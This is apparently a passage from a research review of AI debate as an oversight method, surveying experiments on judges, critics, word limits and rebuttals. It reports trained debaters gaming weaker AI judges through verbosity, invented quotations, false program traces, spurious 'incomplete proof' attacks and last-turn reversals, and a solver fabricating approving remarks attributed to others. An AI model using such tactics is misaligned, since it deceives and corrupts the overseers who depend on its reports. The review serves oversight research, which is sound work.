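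Now suppose a critic raises 40 objections, half of them valid, and the rates of silence rise to 95% for valid objections and 85% for invalid ones. On average, the other debater answers one valid objection and three invalid ones. At 60 words each, the answers take up 240 of the 600 words and leave 360 for the debater's own case. Silence now multiplies the odds that an objection is valid by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the probability from 50% to only about 53%.

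The judge can learn more from the four objections that the debater answered. In the flooded debate, the debater answers 5% of the valid objections and 15% of the invalid ones. An answer therefore lowers the probability that an objection is valid from 50% to 25%, regardless of its content.

Taken together, the unanswered objections aren't strong evidence against the debater either. With 40 objections and room for at most ten answers, at least 30 will go unanswered, however bad they are. A judge who counts each unanswered objection as a separate reason to doubt the debater makes the same mistake as one who treats two witnesses from the same group as independent.

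A debater who has no turn left is silent 100% of the time, whether the opponent's last claim was true or false, so the judge can infer nothing from the silence. Christiano likewise advises judges to assume nothing from an unchallenged claim when no rounds remain.

### A critic who won by writing more

In the main version of the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice could not reply to Bob's critique, so a judge who treated unanswered objections as conceded would have ruled for Bob every time.

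Alice and Bob were the same version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. Working alone, it solved 66.7% of the problems that the researchers had held back from training. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker model early in training.

In the early runs that Bob dominated, his critiques had no length limit and grew much longer. Kenton and colleagues attribute his wins to the judge's verbosity bias, a preference for longer text regardless of quality. A long critique may make many claims or pad out a few, so the result shows that length can help a debater win, but not that Bob won because Alice left claims unanswered. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues note that Bob also had the advantage of fitting his attack to Alice's solution, while she had to write one that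 would stand up to any attack.

The judge in the mathematics experiment came from the Gemini family, and a different judge might have been harder to sway. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared language models' responses to longer and shorter versions of a text. When the extra length was filler, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When only the longer version was complete, all of them usually chose it.

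A solver can also win by repetition when nobody opposes it. In one example from late in training without Bob, Alice repeated a wrong answer of 128 to a counting problem about ten times. In between, she wrote approving remarks and attributed them to Bob and the judge. The judge found her reasoning sound.

### Did the judge stay in touch with the truth?

To see whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones as training went on, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts and *b* the number of wrong answers it refuses. Let *c* be the number of false acceptances and *d* the number of false rejections. Then

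MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

MCC reveals more than the share of correct verdicts, as an invented example shows. Suppose Alice gets 75 of 100 problems right. A careful judge accepts 70 of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones, so 85% of its verdicts are correct and its MCC is about 0.58. A judge that Alice has learned to fool accepts 74 of the right answers and 23 of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are still 76% correct, because most answers are right, but its MCC is only about 0.17.

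When Alice trained on the judge's verdict alone, the MCC fell steadily, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the debate, the MCC stayed level for much longer, and the judge kept working through the mathematics step by step. Alice's accuracy also held up after its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the gain of about two percentage points in peak accuracy. On tasks without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

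The evidence for the higher peak comes from four training runs with Bob and three without. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch went to improving Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in judge hacking may therefore have come from slower training rather than Bob's criticism, though slower training alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

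### What a word limit gains and costs

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's critiques. They stated the limit in his prompt and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the critique Bob showed the judge, not to his private reasoning or to Alice's solution.

Alice's accuracy peaked at a similar level under all three word limits. With 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, but her accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues combined these runs in their main results, so the experiment doesn't show which length is best. They conclude that a critic trained with current models and methods will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restricts it.

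A short critique can be enough to expose an error. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression, and she calculated it at the edge of the range she thought possible. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no allowed numbers reach that edge. The judge checked this and ruled against her. But Kenton and colleagues warn that the length limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle flaw clearly enough for the judge to see it. Limiting length to prevent false rejections can therefore cause false acceptances.

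Instructions alone didn't restrain Bob. One prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, or to name the single error that made the answer wrong. He often conceded early in training, but later he rarely did, and he objected to trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. Another prompt told him to make the strongest possible case against Alice, and it led to the same behaviour. In both cases, training rewarded him for getting the judge to reject her answer. It didn't reward him for following the instructions about honesty, but it did penalise him for exceeding the word limit.

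Limits on the solver worked less well. In a separate test without Bob, the researchers made Alice divide her solution into numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training on the judge's verdict. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. They also tried letting debates end in a draw, which resembles Bowman's proposal to leave unproven questions undecided. In preliminary runs, allowing draws did no better than training without a critic.

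### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could hardly solve the problems on its own anymore, so it had to rely on what the debaters told it.

Bob took advantage of this by routinely inventing direct quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and he added capital letters and bold text for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. These bluffs fitted within Bob's word limit, which restricted how much he said but not whether it was true. A rule that counts only supported claims wouldn't have stopped him either if the judge had accepted an invented quotation as support. Software can check a quotation from Alice's solution against the original, as Michael and colleagues' software did with quotations from stories, but it can't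 check a claim that she misunderstood the question.

The researchers also tried giving Alice a rebuttal with its own word limit. With the weakened judge, both the MCC and Alice's accuracy held up best when she could reply, less well when Bob had the last word, and worst when there was no critic. With the rebuttal, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

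In one debate, Bob told the judge to look closely at a derivative that Alice had calculated, implying there was an error without identifying one. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted her answer. This supports giving the accused side a turn to reply before drawing any conclusion from its silence. But Alice also learned to argue badly, using capital letters and accusing Bob of misconduct, even though the judge now paid more attention to the mathematics.

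Poor critiques harmed Alice's training less than they harmed the judge's verdicts. In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts worse. Alice soon abandoned her instructions and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to earn reward. Her peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without the deceptive instructions.

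### Do extra rounds help, or just extra text?

A rebuttal lets a debater answer the other side, but it also gives the judge more to read. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to separate the benefit of another round from the benefit of extra computation.

The researchers generated many versions of each turn, without training the debaters, and calculated what would happen if each side tended to use the versions that did best with the judge. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. The main judge, the weaker model Qwen3.6-35B, gave a probability that the solution was right. Generating the debates cost about $500 per question.

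The main results cover only 28 questions. These were a mix of programming problems, grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI test, and requests for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems, an effect called judge hacking, but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles. It lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs, although the proposer won more often.

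To control for length, the researchers let the proposer think, without any debate, for as long as the longest combined critique and rebuttal. This improved its solutions, but debate was still better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, so extra computation didn't explain the whole gain there. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did. This control doesn't show whether a longer transcript sways the judge, because it gave the proposer more time to think instead of giving the judge an equally long text with no useful criticism.

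The experiment also didn't test flooding. The researchers prompted critics to choose their one to three strongest objections and explain them in one to three paragraphs. Even so, critics often raised objections and then withdrew them, because the researchers had turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so it had to look for flaws as it wrote. Arcadia Alignment thinks this made the judge doubt a real flaw when the critic finally found one. Making more claims can therefore hurt a debater if the judge sees some of them fail.

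Choosing the critiques that worked best with the judge over ordinary ones made little difference to accuracy on average. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques included a specific input that made the program fail. But the sample was too small to show whether stronger critiques help overall.

One of these programs was meant to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. In a weak critique, the critic worked through several small cases, admitted that the program's formula matched each one, and still insisted that the program had to be wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In the strong critique, the critic pointed to a network with a centre and two branches, for which the formula gives 6, and said that the correct value was 4. The judge's probability fell to zero.

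The critic was right that the program's formula fails in that case, but miscalculated the correct value, which is 5. The first step reaches one branch, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. One specific claim, though partly false, influenced the judge more than a series of vague ones.

More critiques may help if the judge doesn't have to read them all at once. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post averaged the judge's scores for a solution over several debates, each with its own critique. Averaging helped a good deal, while selecting the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging takes more computation, but it prevents a critic from winning by putting 40 objections into one transcript.

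### How little an ideal judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied a mathematical version of the rule that the opponent chooses one claim to decide the debate. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debaters' messages, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. Unread text doesn't count, so a problem can have low query complexity even if the debate transcript is enormous.

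Flooding is harmless in this setting. In the example of the million-gate circuit, Alice makes a million claims, one for each gate, but the judge reads only about 23 bits. A shorter transcript can even give the judge more to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another protocol in which the debaters work backwards through the circuit, choosing one gate in each layer, and the judge reads all of their choices. If the million gates lie in 1,000 layers, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits.

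Their main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly. Doubling the length of the question therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to what the judge reads. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a reasonably short set of notes prepared in advance for each question length. Debate can decide the same problems when the judge reads everything, so reading only O(log *n*) bits doesn't reduce what debate can do in principle.

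To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate in which the judge reads the transcript and calculates who won. They then treat that calculation like the circuit. Alice writes it out, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. The amount the judge must read therefore grows only slowly with the size of the calculation. For a question of a million bits, the judge reads only about 43 bits even if the calculation takes a trillion steps. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits under any protocol.

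In this proof, Bob points the judge to the passage that matters. Without his help, a judge looking for one faulty gate among a million would have to check about half a million on average. The proof assumes Bob is all-powerful, but a real critic may miss the fault, and the judge will then rule for Alice.

Alice also has to know exactly how the judge reasons to write out the judge's calculation. Nobody can do this for a human judge, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't see. Sentences in an argument are also harder to check than gates. The judge can check a gate from three bits and a known rule, but to check one step of a proof, a person may have to read the definitions and assumptions it depends on, and may still not understand it. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how long a human judge would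 need.

The mathematics experiment suggests that pointing out an error may not be enough to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues also used the true answers to train Bob against a fixed version of Alice. He learned to tell her right solutions from her wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying them himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for him to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its verdict.

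## Does the judge check a bare assertion or take it on trust?

A critic who finds an error still has to get the judge to look at it. Requiring the judge to ignore unsupported claims helps only if the judge finds out which claims have support. Researchers have studied whether judges check claims mainly in AI judges, whose written reasoning shows at least roughly what they checked.

An AI judge may trust a debater more readily than a person would, because training often leaves models inclined to agree with whoever they are talking to. But it can trace a program line by line without getting tired. In several of the experiments, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters and may have shared their blind spots. Carro and colleagues found that debates made human judges more accurate, while the effect on AI judges depended on the model. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from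 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

### Siding with the only speaker

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for debates about short stories that only the debaters could read. Before they trained it to judge, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant argued for the right answer only half the time. Even if it had been right every time it disagreed, only 78% of its verdicts would have been correct.

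Arnesen and colleagues retrained this judge on verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments, then trained one small model to win debates and another to win as a lone consultant. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of what the consultant quoted repeated its first. The researchers suggest that a bare assertion looks weaker beside an opponent's well-evidenced claim. If so, competition can put a burden of production on debaters without an explicit rule, as long as the judge gives weight to evidence.

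The judge seemed to gain little from the debaters' replies to each other. It was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% when it read two consultants who hadn't seen each other's cases, and 77% with a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers.

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, judges found a consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. The consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. A judge could therefore score well on those questions by always agreeing, but would also accept all of the consultant's mistakes.

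Kenton and colleagues also asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict. This either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. The researchers suspected that the weaker judges were relying on their own reasoning and ignoring the debaters' better reasoning. It isn't clear that these judges did better by checking claims themselves than by trusting the debaters.

### Five judges and their critics

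Elasky and colleagues tested more capable models in 2026. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic read it and either agreed or disagreed. The critic was told that it would lose if it objected to a solution the judge found correct. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples.

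Most of the proposers' answers were right, so the share of correct verdicts would have flattered a judge who accepted everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called macro-F1. With the same letters as in the formula for the MCC (*a* for right answers accepted, *b* for wrong answers refused, *c* for false acceptances and *d* for false rejections),

macro-F1 = ½ × [2*a* / (2*a* + *c* + *d*) + 2*b* / (2*b* + *c* + *d*)].

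If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts all 100 reaches the correct verdict 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

The table compares consultancy with debate and gives false acceptances as a share of all verdicts. The verification rate is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the puzzle's rule.

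| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | False acceptances | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
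| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge also has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check, instead of summarising them like testimony. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved but failed for the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did less checking once it had a critic.

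This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs. The conditions held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more, and both may simply reflect how capable the models are. Another AI model, Claude Opus, produced the verification rates by scoring the judges' responses against a questionnaire, and no person checked its scores. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 percentage points, which is much too small to explain the drop from 82% to 31%.

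Faulty answer keys can also make a judge look gullible. In the same team's earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to mistakes in the tasks. One task called for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine entries. The debaters gave ten and the judge rightly agreed, which counted as a false acceptance.

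### What checking looks like

The task in one programming problem was to construct a tree (a branching network with a single root) in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points in the tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the problem's own examples, added one trivial case and accepted the program.

The critic made a specific claim that the judge could check: the smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root. The judge derived this itself, then tried a case neither debater had mentioned, a tree of three points with a requested total of 3. The program allowed the request, although the smallest possible total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

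The gpt-oss judge had an easier case and got it wrong. For one problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the proposer's four-line program printed 4. The critic named this input, though it mistakenly said the program would print 0. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, yet the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. The critic had met its burden of production by giving a specific input that anyone could trace, but the judge never traced it.

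Critics can also support a claim with false evidence. In another programming debate, the critic worked through a correct program step by step, left out the line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the faulty calculation. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates but in under 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think it is easier to make a false account of a program's steps plausible than a false puzzle rule, because a judge who isn't running the program can't easily spot the error, while a puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples.

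A judge who checks an answer may still accept the proposer's account of the problem. In at least 89% of the false acceptances that the reviewing model examined on the puzzles, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the proposer had applied it consistently. This may be why explanations from a lone proposer made both right and wrong answers easier to accept. When the Opus judge could read the proposer's defence as well as its answer, false rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, but false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

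### A judge can check and still defer

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The mathematics results suggest that an unopposed defence can make the judge perform worse. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, macro-F1 was 0.641 when the judge saw only the solution, 0.535 when it also read the proposer's defence, and 0.690 when a critic was added. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone and 0.746 with a full debate, so debate only reversed the loss that the one-sided defence had caused.

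Elasky and colleagues also found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. The team suspects that much of debate's benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic who is usually right, even though the judges were told to verify the solution themselves.

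This is hard to reconcile with the 98% verification rate for the same Qwen judge. The discrepancy may be partly because the 98% covers only correct verdicts. Problems that defeat a critic are also likely to be harder for the judge. But a judge could also perform all the steps of checking and still tend to reach the critic's conclusion. If so, the judge's accuracy would depend on the critic's honesty, and training a critic to win could remove that honesty.

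A commenter on the post objected that this format isn't adversarial debate, since the critic may agree, and called it a "scaffolded grader". The objection seems right. The experiment tests whether a judge can use a fairly honest second opinion, which is easier than coping with a critic who is trying to mislead. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges in consultancy say yes more often. The team then reported plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points for the three original pairs that had improved, so the choice of score doesn't explain those gains.

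### Rebuttals and an invented bug

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. For the three pairs that improved, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, adding these speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but didn't make the verdicts more accurate overall. The debaters were untrained, and both sides spoke simultaneously in each round. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, found that a reply from the accused side helped when the judge was very weak.

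Longer debates sometimes gave a judge the chance to make its own mistakes. In one, the proposer's program passed all ten tests, and both debaters said it was correct. The Qwen3.5-35B judge ruled against it, saying that the program would overwrite the last item in a list when a certain variable equalled −1, but the line of code immediately above prevented this. To support its finding, the judge traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

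The judge's instructions may have encouraged this. They included something close to a burden of proof, under which the judge needed a specific input and a traced wrong output to mark a solution wrong. A general argument that the program might fail was not enough. The instructions also created a presumption for the proposer, as the judge was to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. However, the judge was also instructed to work through an example itself and to treat the proposer's defence as biased.

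Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions and ran the judge again on the same transcripts. With a lone consultant, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774. With a debate it hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.847. About half of debate's original advantage on this pair had therefore come from instructions that made the judge worse at evaluating a single speaker. Removing the instructions barely affected a larger Qwen judge. It made the gpt-oss judge worse in debates, partly because that judge started giving verdicts in a format the researchers' software couldn't read.

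This comes close to testing a burden rule, but removing four instructions together doesn't show what any one of them did. Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judge took the instruction to construct its own counterexample as permission to make one up. A standard of proof that demands a specific failing input works only if the judge can tell real failing inputs from invented ones, including any it invented itself.

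### Critics who always said "not proved"

The critics in these experiments had little incentive to object to a good solution, but training can create one. Kenton and colleagues contrast their 2026 experiment with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues' proposers solved more problems as training went on, but their critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism.

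Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B for both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the main judge. In the short version, the critic responded to the proposer's solution and the judge then decided. In the long version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then spoke again before the decision. With the Llama judge, both versions improved the proposer more than training it on the judge's verdict without a critic, though less than training it on the true answers.

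After about 50 training steps of the long version, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, in harsh, emotional terms, as an incomplete and inadequate proof. In the long version, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked right, then attack it in the final turn. The same behaviour appeared more slowly when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

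The judge may in effect have set the burden of proof too high, which the critic then exploited. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't describe or test it as a burden rule. Nearly any solution leaves some steps unstated, and these debaters had at most 768 tokens per turn. A critic could therefore always say that the proof was incomplete, and often be literally correct, without finding a mistake. If the judge rejects a solution on that complaint alone, hardly any answer can pass, and the judge never examines the critic's own claim that the gaps matter.

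The judge may instead have been swayed by the emotional language, whatever standard it was applying. The transcripts fit either explanation. Researchers could tell them apart by giving the judge the same complaints in neutral wording, or by telling it that a missing step counts against a solution only if the critic shows that the step fails.

The proposers improved even though the judge rejected so much of their correct work, because training compared each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same problem. They could learn as long as right answers did better than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, for example, most right answers lose, but being right still raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the judge rejected everything, that difference would disappear and the proposer would learn nothing. The early runs by Kenton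 and colleagues, before they imposed word limits, came close to this because the critic won almost every debate.

Wells and colleagues blamed the game's rules, which rewarded the critic whenever it got a solution rejected, didn't penalize it for dishonesty, and gave it the last word. They proposed making closing statements simultaneous and penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They weren't sure whether such changes would produce a sound method or whether each would just expose another weakness.

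The penalty would put a burden on the critic too, much as prover-estimator debate penalizes the estimator for misplaced doubt. But someone has to decide whether a critique is spurious. If the judge who fell for the critique also makes that decision, the proposer might learn to call every critique spurious.

The researchers ran each version only once, and they had refined the debate prompts more than the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also note that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit the length of the debaters' reasoning. The results are better evidence that a critic can learn this strategy than of how often a critic would learn it.

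### The advantage of speaking last

The critic agreed at first, so the proposer had nothing to rebut. The critic's change of position worked because the proposer had no turn left to answer the objection.

Earlier evidence on speaking last was mixed. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, judges were about as accurate when one debater always replied to the other as when both wrote simultaneously. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence showed that judges can favour the second speaker. Training may explain some of the difference, since an experiment with untrained debaters can miss an advantage that they would learn to use through training. The 2024 debaters were prompted and had no practice at winning, so they may never have learned how to use a final turn.

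Giving the proposer the last word would only move the problem to the other side. If both sides gave their closing statements simultaneously, neither could answer the other's, but each could still save a new argument for its own. Judges in debating competitions disregard new arguments in the final speeches. Under that rule, the judge would have disregarded the attack by the critic that had first agreed.

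This rule is easier for a judge to apply than a rule against unsupported claims, because the judge only has to check whether the objection appeared earlier in the transcript, not whether it is right. But the rule would also exclude a sound objection that the critic noticed late. It wouldn't have helped in the short version of the debate, where the critic made its spurious complaints in its only turn.

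### How far behind can the judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success in debate depends on the abilities of the judge and the debaters. They gave each model one rating for its performance as a judge and another for its performance as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is *E*_J and the debater's is *E*_D, the judge's chance of winning is

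*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_D − *E*_J)/400)).

Engels and colleagues compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. On questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no more successful as debaters. The researchers expected this, since each debater faces an opponent who pushes back. They found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions. On a fourth set, general ability made little difference in either role.

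They then estimated what would happen with a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's response about 91% of the time. The estimate allowed for a chain of supervision, in which each model oversees one slightly stronger than itself. Debate had a 51.7% chance of success, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% in three other oversight games. The debate result is barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

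The figure depends on straight lines fitted to a limited set of models and on Chatbot Arena votes, which reflect people's preferences as well as a model's ability. It also applies to debaters that hadn't been trained against the judge. Still, the other experiments also found that a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after reading a debate about a hidden article than when it answered with neither the debate nor the article.

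A judge can also be strong enough to need little help. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, which was as capable as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. The larger judge found most of the errors without a critic. Debate seems to help most when the judge can't find an error alone but can confirm it once a critic points it out.

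### What the rule asks of the judge

Suppose a judge disregards any objection to a program unless the critic names an input on which the program supposedly fails. Critics will learn to name one every time, and the failure will be real if the program is wrong and invented if the program is right. A judge who believes 90% of the real failures and 10% of the invented ones is nine times as likely to be convinced when the program is wrong as when it is right. If this judge starts at even odds and is convinced, they should put the probability of an error at 90%. A judge who believes 90% of both kinds learns nothing from the claimed failure, even though the critic has obeyed the rule.

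If the judge must be 75% sure before rejecting the program, it has to accept genuine inputs at least three times as often as invented ones. The rule can't give the judge that ability, but it can make the task easier by getting the critic to state something specific, as in the debate about the tree, where the judge only had to try a very small case.

Software could sometimes do the checking instead. A computer can compare a quotation with the original text or run a program on the critic's input, which would have exposed the special case that the gpt-oss judge invented. Such checks are harder to arrange for a claim that an experiment has a hidden confound or that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, and Elasky and colleagues eventually want to use debate for these kinds of work.

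One recommendation is for developers to first test the critic and the judge on a sample of questions with known answers, to see whether the critic is the better classifier and whether the judge checks what it is told. Two others are to reward critics for tests that could prove them wrong, and to let a judge find that neither side has supported its claim. The judge would need to hold the critic to the same standard as the proposer, so that an unsupported "not proved" doesn't count as a reason to reject the answer.

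## Do debates bring human judges to the right answer?

People can't trace a program as patiently as an AI judge can, but they set the goals that AI systems are supposed to serve. Irving and colleagues had human judges in mind when they proposed debate. Experiments with human judges mostly test whether they choose the right answer more often after a debate than with less help. Judges have done well when the debaters could show them genuine passages from a text, and much less well when the debaters could only make assertions, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

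### Early debates that made no difference

Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate in two 2022 studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Both used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debates were fixed at one or two turns, so a judge who was still unsure couldn't ask for more. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues describe these debates as short and without full access to the information. In a single turn, neither side can refute the other, and refutation is the part of a debate that is supposed to help the judge.

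### A judge who decides when to stop

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end each debate. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge had not seen. The debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously, then took turns with the judge. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that software had checked against the story.

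Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which they questioned a single adviser. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% instead of 5.8%).

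Lone consultants quoted more in each round (402 characters) than the two debaters did together (362). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges give little weight to a consultant's word, so consultants have to support it with evidence, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it. If so, these judges were applying something like the burden of contesting without being told to.

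An unanswered claim deserves this credit only if the opponent had a chance to answer it. Judges had stopped after the opening statements in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they changed their minds, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the new verdict. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations so that the debaters can reply.

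The scoring system may have encouraged judges to stop early, since each extra round lowered their score by 0.05 points. But a confident mistake lowered it much more. A judge who gave the wrong answer a probability of 95% scored log₂(0.05), or about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, only slightly better than the −1 they would have received for staying at 50% and stopping immediately.

Judges could also use their turns to question the debaters or to place burdens on them. The researchers didn't compare judges who did this with judges who didn't, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

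The comparison with consultancy has weaknesses. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of participants changed over those months. The result also depended on who was arguing. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated its quotations. It was also poor at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to show them that those answers were wrong.

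### AI debaters and three fixed rounds

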